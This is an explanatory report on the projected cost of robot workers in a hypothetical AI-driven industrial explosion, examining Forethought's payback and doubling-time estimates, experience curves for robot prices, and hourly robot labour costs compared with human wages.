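# The projected cost of robot workers in an AI-driven industrial explosion

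## What a robot costs and earns in Forethought's calculation

The industrial explosion is a hypothetical rapid, accelerating growth in physical production. It would begin once AI-directed robots and factories can build more robots and factories, which could then build still more. It is the physical counterpart of the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. The speed of an industrial explosion would depend heavily on how much a robot costs to make and how much work it does.

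Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar chose the name "industrial explosion" for this process and made a first attempt at estimating its speed in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They published it in May 2025 as a "rough research note" to get feedback, and warned that they were "less confident in its methods and conclusions". The note gives a price for present-day humanoids, an estimate of what one of them could earn under ideal conditions, and experience curves from other industries, which show how unit costs fall as production accumulates. It gives no hourly cost of robot labour and no single future price for a robot.

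Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work, but AI systems plan it and coach them in real time, for instance through phones whose cameras and microphones follow what they do. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with roughly 2X from more productive individuals, 3X from better-run firms and 2X from people who move into manual jobs once AI has taken over cognitive work. The supply of human labour then limits output, and demand for more labour drives the development of fully autonomous robot factories. In this stage, many machines in many factories would make parts for one another, so the whole array would reproduce even though no single robot would copy itself. Humanoids matter mainly at the start, because most existing equipment suits a human body.

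The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build structures at the atomic scale. Small things are quicker to build than large ones, so the amount of physical labour might eventually double in days or weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, the page for a later podcast conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, keeps the same sequence but renames the robot stage "autonomous replicators" and the nanotechnology stage "atomically precise manufacturing".

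The price of a robot enters the calculation at the stage of autonomous factories. From then on, Davidson and Hadshar measure the speed of growth by the doubling time, which is how long the world's stock of robots takes to double. The most recent doubling took six years. If robots make robots and the technology doesn't improve, the stock grows at a constant rate, and if robots become twice as easy to make, that rate doubles. Cheaper robots therefore mean faster growth, provided they can do the work.

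### Five months to pay for itself

In the note, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways, one using factory data and the other using a robot's earnings. For the earnings estimate, they imagine that self-replicating humanoid robots "drop from the sky tomorrow" and estimate the payback time, which is how long a robot must work before the value of its output equals its production cost.

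Forethought puts the annual pay of an American manual labourer at about $40,000. A robot can work day and night, which makes it worth three workers, and Forethought assumes that it is also twice as productive as an average worker while it works. One robot therefore provides six human-equivalent workers, each being the amount of robot capacity that produces what one full-time person produces. At $40,000 each, their work is worth $240,000 a year. The robot costs about $100,000 to make, so it earns back its cost in 0.42 years, or five months.

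The wage is sound. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual mean wages for the largest occupations, May 2025* lists a mean of $42,260 for people who move freight, stock and materials by hand. For the same occupation, O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, a page of the US occupational database, lists a median of $40,240. A tenth of workers earn $31,270 or less, and a tenth earn $55,140 or more. The 3X multiplier for hours is also reasonable, because three 40-hour weeks come to 120 hours, which leaves a robot 48 hours a week for charging and repairs.

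Davidson and Hadshar set the price of a robot at $100,000, from a range of $30,000 to $150,000 in Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024). The bank's analysts estimated that a lower-end humanoid cost $30,000 to manufacture and a state-of-the-art one $150,000, down from $50,000 and $250,000 a year earlier. They also wrote that nobody had yet proven the viability of a mass-produced, general-purpose humanoid. The $100,000 is therefore the price of a machine that could not do the work assumed in the calculation.

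Dividing the price by six gives about $16,700 of capital for each human-equivalent worker, a figure the note doesn't state. This is a one-off outlay equal to about five months' pay. At the $30,000 end of the price range, the outlay falls to $5,000 and the payback time to a month and a half. At $150,000, they rise to $25,000 and seven and a half months.

To get from payback time to doubling time, Davidson and Hadshar treat them as the same thing. After five months each robot has produced enough to pay for a second, so the stock can double. This holds only if all of the output goes into making more robots. (If the robots reinvested their earnings continuously instead of waiting until they had a full robot's worth, the stock would grow like compound interest and double in about three and a half months.)

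The five-month figure assumes that the robots perform every physical task as well as a human, yet cost the same as today's much less capable humanoids. It also assumes that an unlimited supply of AI systems directs them for free, at the level of the most productive human workers. The calculation leaves out electricity, repairs and interest, which would have to be subtracted from the $240,000.

The least realistic assumption may be that a robot's output keeps today's value. A billion robots would push wages down, so each would earn less. Building a robot also takes labour, so robots would cost less to build. The payback time would therefore lengthen by less than if that cost stayed the same, though how much less depends on labour's share of the cost.

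### Is a robot worth two good workers per shift?

The claim that a robot produces twice as much per hour as an average worker has weaker support than the rest of the calculation. In a footnote, Davidson and Hadshar cite O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), *The Best and the Rest*, and report that a worker one standard deviation up is twice as productive as the median worker, with 7 times and 25 times for two and three standard deviations. O'Boyle and Aguinis counted articles in leading journals by 490,185 researchers in 54 fields. They compared the median researcher with those at the percentiles where a normal distribution would place one, two and three standard deviations. The 2, 7 and 25 are differences from the median in number of articles, not multiples of it, and they don't measure manual work. The paper's other samples are entertainers, politicians and athletes.

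Davidson and Hadshar cite better evidence elsewhere in the note, in their discussion of AI-directed human labour. They use two studies of mostly manual jobs, in which a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 and 1.9 times the mean. The higher figure comes from *It does not matter how hard you work* (Sheveleva, Jones and Harris, 2023), which followed 540 workers in a British retailer's warehouse as they moved products from delivery to storage, over some 2.6 million transactions. The standard deviation between workers was 0.22 on a logarithmic scale, so three standard deviations multiply output by about 1.9. The lower figure agrees with *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which puts one standard deviation of output at 19% of the average in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs and 32% in skilled jobs. A worker three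 standard deviations above the average would therefore produce just under 1.6 times the average in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs and just under twice the average in skilled ones.

The very best manual workers are therefore about twice as productive as the average. On a normal curve, roughly one worker in 740 is at least three standard deviations above the mean, and the calculation assumes that every robot performs at that level or slightly above it.

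O'Boyle and Aguinis found that a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution fitted about 94% of their 198 samples better than a normal curve did. In such a distribution, the top performers are much further ahead. The warehouse data also had a long tail, but mostly because some products were easier to work with than others. The average worker was 4.6 times as productive on easy products as on hard ones, while a worker at the 90th percentile was only 1.9 times as productive as one at the 10th. For this kind of work, at least, there seem to be few exceptional workers for a robot to imitate.

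Swapping in the other factors changes less than one might expect. The table keeps the 3X for hours and varies only the productivity factor.

| Productivity per hour | Human-equivalent workers | Capital cost per worker, $100,000 robot | Payback, $30,000 robot | Payback, $100,000 robot | Payback, $150,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2X (the note) | 6 | $16,700 | 1.5 months | 5 months | 7.5 months |
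| 1.9X | 5.7 | $17,500 | 1.6 months | 5.3 months | 7.9 months |
| 1.6X | 4.8 | $20,800 | 1.9 months | 6.3 months | 9.4 months |
| 1X | 3 | $33,300 | 3 months | 10 months | 15 months |

One could also argue for more than 2X. AI direction might make robots more productive than the best humans, and AI could also run whole firms better, a gain that Davidson and Hadshar put at about 3X and leave out of the payback calculation. But AI direction would help human workers too. In the note's sequence, it has already doubled an ordinary labourer's output before the robot factories arrive. The robot's remaining advantage over that labourer is its longer hours, so it replaces three people instead of six, at a cost of $33,300 per person replaced. Its payback time is still five months, because its output is unchanged.

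### From five months to about a year

Davidson and Hadshar do not believe the five months either. They call the calculation too simplistic and correct it, twice upwards and once downwards.

The largest correction concerns factories. The $100,000 already includes a small share of the cost of a factory, whose building and machines last for years. But a robot population that doubles needs twice as many factories, and they have to be built within the doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar therefore multiply the factory part of the cost by the number of years over which owners now spread the cost of a factory, divided by the doubling time. If owners spread it over ten years, a one-year doubling time makes that part of the cost ten times as high, and a two-year doubling time makes it five times as high. A five-month doubling time would make it 24 times as high, which rules out the original answer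 of five months.

They judge that a two-year doubling time survives the correction, because a robot produces "6X as much value" in two years as in five months while the factory costs rise only fivefold. The arithmetic is slightly off, since 24 months is 4.8 times five months. The conclusion holds up anyway. Write T for the doubling time in years and s for the share of a robot's $100,000 that pays for factories and equipment. The robots break even, in thousands of dollars, when

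240 × T = 100 × [(1 − s) + s × 10 / T]

This equation follows from Davidson and Hadshar's multiplier, though they do not write it out or solve it. T is 1.1 years if factories make up a fifth of the cost, 1.6 years if they make up half, and 2.0 years if they make up all of it.

The other reason for a longer doubling time is the cost of rushing construction. A new factory now takes one to two years to build. Doubling the robot population in five months would require building factories in weeks, which Davidson and Hadshar describe as a 50X speedup. They expect this to add very large costs and doubt that it is possible at all without significant technological progress. At a two-year doubling time, the added cost would be small. After accounting for both factories and rushed construction, they raise their estimate from five months to between one and two years.

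Davidson and Hadshar then lower their estimate of the doubling time to "about 1 year or less". The present cost of a robot includes the pay of engineers, managers and other knowledge workers, and in their scenario AI does all of that work for free. They assume, without offering data, that this pay is half of the cost, so removing it halves the doubling time.

The halving is also too generous by the note's own logic, because a shorter doubling time raises the factory multiplier, which offsets part of the saving. If every cost in the equation above is halved, including factory construction, T falls by only about 30%, from 1.1 years to 0.7 if factories are a fifth of the cost and from 2.0 to 1.4 if they are all of it. "About a year" is still a fair reading of that range. "Or less" is true only if factories account for no more than about two fifths of a robot's cost, before any penalty for haste.

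The summary table in the appendix inverts the payback formula, giving the doubling time as the wage of a productive worker divided by the cost of a robot. With the note's numbers, that gives a growth rate of 2.4 per year rather than a length of time. The text correctly divides the cost by the wage.

The note also contradicts itself on the initial doubling time. The body puts it "on the order of a year", and the summary table gives about one year for both methods, but the appendix discussion concludes with "a few years". Most of the reasons just before that line favour faster growth, since people will help to build the early robots and existing factories can switch to robot production before anyone needs new ones. Only the historical precedents are slower than a year. Davidson and Hadshar observe that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was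 strong. They start from one year when they estimate how fast growth could eventually become. They also say they put less weight on the payback method than on the factory data.

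## How far the price of a robot could fall

The payback calculation keeps the price of a robot at $100,000 however many robots there are. In practice, goods usually get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience in making them. Theodore Wright described the pattern for aeroplanes in 1936: whenever cumulative production doubles, unit cost falls by about the same percentage. Economists call this an experience curve, or Wright's law. Davidson and Hadshar measure its steepness in doublings per halving, which is how many times production must double before unit cost halves. If d is that number, then

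cost = starting cost × (production ratio)^(−1/d)

where the production ratio is how many times larger cumulative production has become. Each doubling cuts the cost by 50% if d is 1, by 21% if d is 3 and by 13% if d is 5.

Over many doublings, these differences lead to very different prices. A 1,000-fold scale-up is about ten doublings. If d is 3, that scale-up divides the price by the cube root of 1,000, or 10, so a $100,000 robot would cost $10,000. If d is 5, the robot would cost about $25,000, and if d is 1, it would cost $100.

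### Curves borrowed from other industries

Davidson and Hadshar say they have no trustworthy data on how robot prices respond to production, so they borrow figures from other sectors. Most come from *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), which compiled costs and output for 62 technologies. Others come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measured how much research it takes to sustain progress. The robot figure comes from *Industrial Robot Cost Declines Should Trigger Tipping Points in Demand*, a forecast by the investment manager ARK Invest that, as Davidson and Hadshar point out, does not provide its raw data. The last two columns below convert Davidson and Hadshar's figures into percentages and prices.

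| Sector | Doublings per halving | Source | Fall per doubling | $100,000 robot after a 1,000-fold scale-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | Nagy and colleagues | 50–7% | $100–50,000 |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | Nagy and colleagues | 50–24% | $100–6,300 |
| Energy | 2–10 | Nagy and colleagues | 29–7% | $3,200–50,000 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | Nagy and colleagues | 29–13% | $3,200–25,000 |
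| Aggregate economy | 3 | Bloom and colleagues | 21% | $10,000 |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | Bloom and colleagues | 29–7% | $3,200–50,000 |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | Bloom and colleagues | 97% | Less than a cent |
| Robots | 1 | ARK Invest | 50% | $100 |

From these figures, Davidson and Hadshar judge that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before their cost halves. They don't explain how they chose this range. It runs from ARK's figure for robots to the highest figure for electrical goods, and it leaves out the values of up to 10 from chemicals, energy and farming. They also exclude Moore's law as an outlier.

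The range looks reasonable against a more detailed set of estimates, although much of the underlying data is the same. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, fitted curves to 51 technologies, and 41 of them have a d between 1 and 5. The value is 2.6 for solar panels, 4.9 for primary aluminium and 14 for wind turbines. Seven products have values below 1, but their output grew by about 6% a year or less, and the method of estimating past production makes the curve look steeper for slow-growing products. Among products with fast-growing output, hard disks (1.1) and transistors (1.2) have the steepest curves. If d were 1, robots would get cheaper with each doubling faster than transistors did.

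ARK Invest expected industrial robots to cost less than $11,000 each by 2025, with sales of 3.4 million that year. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers made about 570,000 robot arms in 2025. The price forecast seems to have been wrong too. The consultancy Deloitte projects that a million industrial robots will sell for $21 billion in 2030, or $21,000 each, and its comparison with 2024 implies a similar price in that year. The missed forecast casts doubt on the 50% figure but doesn't refute it, because Wright's law predicts a price only for a given amount of production, and production fell far short. However, according to ARK data cited by the accountancy firm EY, the average price took eleven years to halve, from $47,000 in 2011 to $23,000 in 2022. If d were 1, cumulative production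 would have only doubled in that time. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, which suggests that d is somewhat above 1.

### Research effort is not production

The 0.2 for Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, doesn't belong in a table of experience curves. If it referred to units produced, each doubling of output would cut the cost by 97%, but the transistor curve that Lafond and colleagues fitted implies a cut of about 44%.

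Bloom and colleagues were measuring diminishing returns to research. In their model, technology grows at the rate

growth rate = α × A^(−β) × S

where A is the level of technology, S is research effort, α is a constant and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. The working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* shows where the 0.2 comes from. Chip density grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by 7% a year, and 7/35 is 0.2. To keep density growing at the same pace, the industry therefore had to raise its research effort by a fifth of a doubling, or about 15%, each time density doubled. Research effort has grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s, which is just over four doublings, while density doubled about twenty times.

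Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge the difference in a footnote. They treat these figures as doublings of cumulative research spending, and assume that spending on robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does. They think this is roughly reasonable because more robots yield more data and more chances to experiment. In the chip industry, though, output grew far faster than research, which is why the same technology can have a value of 0.2 measured by research and 1.2 measured by output. The figure of 3 for the aggregate economy, the middle of their range, rests on the same assumption. If robot research grows more slowly than the robot population, a halving will take more than three doublings of robots. The working paper gives 3.4 instead of 3, which would leave the robot at about $13,000 instead of $10,000 after a 1,000-fold scale-up. Three is still a sensible central value, mainly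 because solar panels, which do have a proper experience curve, are close to it.

### Does production cause the fall?

A more basic problem is that nobody knows how much of the fall in cost comes from production. Nagy and colleagues tested several formulas by using data up to a past date to forecast later costs, then comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best. A formula in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year did almost as well, because output grew exponentially in most of the industries they studied. That growth makes the effect of learning from production hard to separate from the effect of time.

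In an industrial explosion, predictions based on production would differ from those based on time. Suppose that ten doublings of production that would normally take thirty years happen in ten. At d = 3, Wright's law predicts the full tenfold price cut within those ten years. If time were the real driver, ten years would bring a third of the progress, and the price would fall by a little over half. Lafond and colleagues add that falling prices may also increase production, since people buy more when prices are lower. Their data came from experience curves published by other researchers, and they kept only technologies that had improved significantly, so the typical product may well have a flatter curve.

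Forecasts are also uncertain even when the curve is correct. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for the expected error, which grows with the length of the forecast and shrinks with the number of years of data. If robot costs were as volatile as those of solar panels and a forecaster had five years of data, a typical error after ten years would be a factor of about 2.5 in either direction. A forecast of $10,000 would mean roughly $4,000 to $25,000, even if the forecaster knew how many robots the world would build.

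### From $10,000 to the price of the metal

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reached a similar central estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025). He starts from the same $100,000 robot and assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar energy. He found estimates of 5% to 40% for other industries. A 20% fall corresponds to d = 3.1, so a 1,000-fold increase in production from about 10,000 robots a year would reduce the cost to about $10,000 a robot. This only weakly supports Davidson and Hadshar's figure, since both estimates extrapolate from other industries.

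Todd suggests that the cost of a humanoid might eventually fall another tenfold, to $1,000, because a car also costs about $10,000 to manufacture and a humanoid needs only about a tenth of the materials. He doubles this to $2,000 in case the parts for fine motor control remain hard to make. By his own figures, a robot weighs 80 kg and a car 1,500 kg, so the robot needs closer to a twentieth of the materials. His estimate of $1,000 to $2,000 works out to $12.50 to $25 per kilogram, compared with less than $7 for the car. The difference leaves some room for motors and sensors, which cost more per kilogram than body panels. But cars reached their present cost after a century of mass production. If the cost of robots falls 20% with each doubling of production, going from $10,000 to $1,000 would take another 1,000-fold scale-up, to 10 billion robots a year.

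The $100 robot is much harder to believe. At 80 kg, it would cost $1.25 per kilogram. Steel can be cheaper than that, but aluminium has sold for more in recent years and copper for several times as much. Denain and Rivière also count 20 to 40 reducers in a humanoid, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. If everything else in the machine were free, a $100 robot would leave $2.50 to $5 for each reducer.

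Materials could get cheaper, but probably not because of robots. Ten million 80 kg robots weigh 0.8 million tonnes, which is 0.6% of the weight of the cars the world makes in a year. Metal producers' costs fall only slowly as their cumulative output grows, and demand on that scale would add little to it. A robot's price could still halve with each doubling for a while, until materials made up most of it. If materials accounted for $1,000 of the original $100,000 and their price stayed the same, while every other cost followed d = 1, the robot would cost about $1,100 after a 1,000-fold scale-up. The low end of Davidson and Hadshar's range is therefore usable for the first few doublings but misleading after that.

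### Would superintelligence steepen the curve?

All of these curves record how fast human engineers learned. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, raised this with Davidson in an online discussion of the note. He expected superintelligent AI to need fewer doublings for each halving, because it could learn faster and with fewer experiments.

Davidson expected mainly a one-time gain from AI. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot built, it would learn from a million robots what human engineers would have learned from ten million, and the price would drop by a factor of 10^(1/d), or about 2.2 at d = 3. After that, each halving of the price would again take three doublings of cumulative production. Davidson also objected that a permanently steeper curve would require AI's advantage in learning per robot to keep growing, from perhaps ten to one to more than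 a thousand to one, and he saw no reason why it should.

Kokotajlo answered with a thought experiment in which mediocre ten-year-olds run a robot company with their parents' money. Davidson's view implies that they would need ten times as much production as Tesla to reach a given price, but would otherwise do as well. Davidson replied that the children might never make a working robot, or might be unable to bring its price below some very high level. Perhaps human engineers would also reach a price they couldn't get below, though a lower one, while superintelligence could keep reducing it.

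Kokotajlo thought this was exactly how the advantage could become extreme, because a group that has stopped improving can't catch up however much more it produces. He gave the example of a rope bridge, which modern engineers can build correctly on the first attempt because they know the physics, while an ancient culture might have failed a thousand times first. He also suggested that firewood had cost about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, despite enormous growth in production, until people mechanised logging.

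Davidson agreed that an experience curve probably flattens near the limits of the current technology, and that further progress then requires research into a new approach. He accepted that the gap could become extreme if humans reached a plateau and AI didn't. He also thought that AI might discover better ways of organising research, much as people once developed the scientific method, and learn perhaps 10,000 times as much per robot. At d = 3, that would cut the price about 22-fold. He conceded that if the gain arrived gradually, it would look like a permanently steeper curve.

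The two views give fairly close prices after the first 1,000-fold scale-up. With d at 3, a tenfold gain in learning lowers the price to about $4,600, compared with $10,000 without it. If the curve steepened from 3 to 2, the price would be about $3,200. The gap is proportionally wider after a million-fold scale-up, at about $460 and $100, but by then the cost of materials is likely to matter more than the slope. Historical data can't settle which view is right, because no industry has had superintelligent engineers.

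### What has happened to humanoid prices

Humanoids have recently become cheaper at a rate that fits the middle of the range. Davidson and Hadshar cite Goldman Sachs's estimate that manufacturing costs recently fell by 40% a year, against an earlier forecast of 15–20%, though the think tank RethinkX specifies that the 40% fall happened in a single year. Denain and Rivière find that humanoid output doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025. Two doublings in a year and a 40% fall in cost give d = 2.7, which is close to the figure for solar panels. The match is only rough, because the cost and output figures cover different periods and the calculation uses annual output instead of cumulative production.

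Other prices are harder to interpret. RethinkX reports that one leading manufacturer's average price fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025. But an average also falls when a company starts selling smaller or simpler models, and a small humanoid that can walk and wave is not a human-equivalent worker. The market research firm IDTechEx expects a slower decline, from an average of $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 by 2030, according to Humanoid.guide's *IDTechEx forecasts humanoid robot costs will fall sharply by 2030*. That is about 17% a year. Entry-level four-legged robots already cost about $1,600, according to Denain and Rivière. That is within Todd's eventual range for humanoids, but these robots are built for jobs like inspection and surveillance and lack the arms and hands that manual work requires.

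### How many robots the world can build by 2030

The accuracy of a price projected from an experience curve depends on the production forecast behind it. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. They warn against extrapolating the six-month doubling time, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Instead, they suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, and ask how far production could rise in three years.

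New factories are a fairly modest obstacle, since they can take as little as six to nine months to build in China, although more than two years is normal in the West. Reducers are the tightest constraint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid of the kind Denain and Rivière consider needs six, so there would be enough for 500,000 robots a year if all of them went into humanoids. Each robot also needs four cycloidal reducers, and production of 2 million a year sets the same limit. Suppliers can expand, because making reducers requires neither clean rooms nor the precision of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière judge that an annual rate of 1.5–3 million humanoids is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, that 5–10 million is plausible, and that exceeding 15 million would require things to go unusually well. They assume that ordinary people run the expansion, without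 robots that build robots, so production could grow faster in an industrial explosion.

Going from 16,000 a year to 1.5–3 million is 6.5 to 7.5 doublings. Starting from $100,000, the price at the end of 2030 would be:

| Doublings per halving | 1.5 million a year | 3 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,100 | $530 |
| 3 | $22,000 | $17,500 |
| 5 | $40,000 | $35,000 |

These prices are probably too low, because annual output is a poor substitute for cumulative production in such a young industry. Davidson and Hadshar count fewer than 100,000 humanoids made as of 2025, including tens of thousands of social and companion robots. If the starting point is near 100,000 and the total reaches 3 million by the end of 2030, cumulative production will have doubled only about five times. With d at 3, the robot would cost about $32,000. If manufacturers learned little about building machines for manual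 work from those early social robots, the starting point is lower and the price falls further.

The robot would also have to be good enough to replace a worker. Denain and Rivière's parts list is for a low- to mid-range humanoid without very dexterous hands, which may be enough for warehouses and light manufacturing. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand. If most manufacturers needed hands like that, each robot could require three or more times as many reducers, which would raise its cost and mean fewer robots could be built from a given supply of reducers.

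## What robot labour would cost per hour compared with wages

An employer choosing between a robot and a worker needs to compare their hourly costs. Davidson and Hadshar don't calculate an hourly cost for robots, but Todd estimates one in an article they cite for how long it would take to produce millions of robots. He spreads the price of a robot over its working life, then adds maintenance, electricity and AI computation.

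### Todd's route to less than $1 an hour

Todd starts with a $10,000 robot, the price he expects after a 1,000-fold increase in production. If it works around the clock for three years, or 26,280 hours, the hardware costs $0.38 an hour, which he rounds to $0.40. He allows another 33% of the purchase price each year for maintenance, compared with about 10% for a car. Over three years, maintenance costs as much as the robot itself, which doubles the hourly cost. Tesla's Optimus humanoid draws about 0.3 kW, which adds $0.03 an hour at American electricity prices and brings the total so far to $0.79.

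Computation would cost far more than the machine at first. Todd estimates that a person takes in or produces about 300 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) of text a minute, and multiplies this by ten to allow for video and checking. That makes 180,000 tokens an hour, which cost about $10 from OpenAI's o1 model when he wrote in January 2025. He expects algorithms to become three times as efficient every year, making the cost negligible within six years. At that rate, the $10 would fall to $1.11 after two years, $0.37 after three and about a cent after six. The $10,000 robot would cost less than $1 an hour in total after about three and a half years.

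A $2,000 robot would cost $0.15 an hour in hardware and maintenance, and electricity would bring the total to $0.18. Todd's estimate of less than $0.20 an hour also requires the cost of computation to fall for nearly six years. He concludes that robots would cost 10 to 100 times less than workers in rich countries. Forethought's figure of $40,000 a year for a human worker is $20 an hour over 2,000 hours, which is 20 times Todd's higher figure of $1 and 100 times his lower figure of $0.20.

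The computing cost is the weakest part of the estimate. The price of text from a language model is a poor guide to the cost of controlling a robot's hands, which may need adjusting many times a second. The threefold annual fall in cost also applies to a fixed level of ability, so costs would fall more slowly if better robots needed larger models. Todd limits the estimate to robots that can truly substitute for people, and he expects early robots to fall short of that standard.

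### The same sum for a $100,000 robot

Todd's method can be used to calculate an hourly cost for Forethought's $100,000 robot, although neither he nor Davidson and Hadshar did so. Hardware and maintenance each cost $3.81 an hour, so with electricity the robot costs about $7.60 per operating hour, excluding computation. Davidson and Hadshar's 2X productivity factor halves this to about $3.80 per human-equivalent hour (the work an average person does in an hour), or about a fifth of the $20 wage.

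This mixes two sets of assumptions, because Todd's robot never stops and Forethought's works only three times as long as a person. With 6,000 operating hours a year instead of 8,760, the cost rises to about $5.60 per human-equivalent hour. Adding computation at Todd's initial $10 per operating hour brings it to $10.60. A robot at today's price would then cost about half as much as a worker, if it had the abilities Forethought assumes. Without the 2X productivity factor, it would cost slightly more than the worker.

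### Binder's robot and its share of a data centre

Damon Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, assumes a cheaper robot and more expensive labour. He values the work at $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours in a year, which gives about $260,000. A robot body that costs $30,000 to produce therefore pays for itself in about six weeks. The annual earnings are close to Forethought's $240,000, but Binder assumes higher pay and longer hours instead of exceptional productivity. He calls the figure conservative because employing a person costs more than the wage, but it is generous on hours because it leaves no time for repairs. The $30,000 assumes mass production, and he puts the present cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

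Binder calculates computing costs from hardware instead of tokens. He uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 1 petaFLOP/s, or a million billion arithmetic operations a second, is plausibly enough to match the human brain. A server with eight AI chips delivers about 30 times that. Because it can run around the clock, while people work about 2,000 hours a year, one server can replace about 130 workers. With its share of the building, power supply and cooling, the server costs about $425,000, or roughly $3,300 per worker. Binder says it pays for itself in about a week, but his own figure of $70,000 a year per worker gives two and a half weeks.

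He also quotes a rental price of $2.50 an hour per chip. At that price, an hour of brain-equivalent computation costs about $0.67, a fifteenth of Todd's starting figure. But Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's computation spans four orders of magnitude. If 1 petaFLOP/s is in the middle, the cost could be anywhere from less than a cent to $67 an hour. At $67, a robot would cost more than twice as much as a $30-an-hour worker, even if its body were free.

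If Binder's robot has the three-year life and maintenance costs that Todd assumes, it costs about $2.40 an hour, including electricity. Adding computation raises this to about $3, a tenth of the $30 wage. Binder's own estimate is similar, with robots and computing replacing a worker at roughly 8% of the current wage.

### What happens if the robot is slow

All of these estimates assume that a robot works at least as fast as a person. A 2026 Epoch AI review found that autonomous robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. The table applies Todd's method to a range of speeds. A slow robot also uses more computation for each job, so the last column gives the amount to add for every $1 that computation costs per operating hour.

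| Speed relative to a person | $2,000 robot | $10,000 robot | $30,000 robot | $100,000 robot | Add per $1 of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | $0.09 | $0.40 | $1.20 | $3.80 | $0.50 |
| Same speed | $0.18 | $0.79 | $2.30 | $7.60 | $1 |
| 3 times slower | $0.55 | $2.40 | $6.90 | $23 | $3 |
| 5 times slower | $0.91 | $4 | $12 | $38 | $5 |
| 10 times slower | $1.80 | $7.90 | $23 | $76 | $10 |

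If robots work five times slower than humans, the $100,000 robot costs about $38 per human-equivalent hour, nearly twice the wage, while the $10,000 robot costs about $4. But if computation adds $10 for each hour a robot runs, even the $10,000 robot would cost $54 per human-equivalent hour.

Epoch AI points out that a robot can make up for its slowness by working 20 hours a day. Longer hours raise its daily output, though a robot five times slower than a person would still do only four hours' worth of human work a day. They don't lower the figures in the table, which are already based on a robot that never stops.

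Robots' speed compared with people's varies a great deal between tasks. In an hour-long demonstration, a humanoid made by the company Figure sorted packages with more than 95% reliability but about four times slower than an average worker. Robots from DYNA Robotics fold napkins at about 60% of human speed, and one ran for 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate. Another company's robot takes at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans. That company's robots succeeded only about 52% of the time on a set of difficult tasks that included turning a key in a lock. At that rate, each success takes about two attempts, which nearly doubles the cost on top of any increase from slowness, even if nothing breaks.

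A few robots already work at about human speed. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows warehouse items, is nearly as fast as a person at each operation. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, seems to unload boxes faster than people do. Both do a narrow job in a setting that suits them. The battery maker CATL reports that its humanoids plug in connectors at human speed with 99% reliability, which is more impressive because the attached cables bend and twist.

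Slow robots can also improve quickly. According to Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, one company's robots in a logistics centre went from about 100 items an hour to 1,200, matching skilled workers, after half a year of adjustments. Nobody has published what the engineers' time cost.

### What one company charges

The best commercial evidence comes from Agility Robotics, whose humanoid Digit moves containers in warehouses and factories. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) gives prices for the next version from the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A customer can buy the robot for about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, which comes to about $400,000 over five years. Leasing costs $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee,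 or about $535,000 over five years.

A robot's hourly cost depends on how many hours it works. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Chaddha and Minevich, 2026) calculates that a purchased Digit, Agility's robot, costs about $40 an hour on one shift and $20 on two. Agility compares it with a worker who costs about $30 an hour including benefits, so the robot has to run for more than 2,700 hours a year to be cheaper. The company's financial model assumes 120 hours a week, or about 31,000 hours in five years, according to Huxiu. That would lower the cost to about $13 an hour for a buyer and $17 for a customer who leases.

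These figures are roughly in line with Todd's method, which gives about $15 an hour for a $200,000 robot. Agility charges 18% of the purchase price a year for upkeep, including software, which is less than Todd assumes, and it expects the robot to last two years longer. But the 31,000 hours are a projection, and the company's whole fleet had worked about 65,000 hours by September 2026. Rojas (2026) points out in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* that Agility also assumes Digit does as much in an hour as a person, without having published how many containers it moves. JPMorgan estimates that matching one worker currently takes about two humanoids, which would raise the buyer's cost from $13 to $26 an hour.

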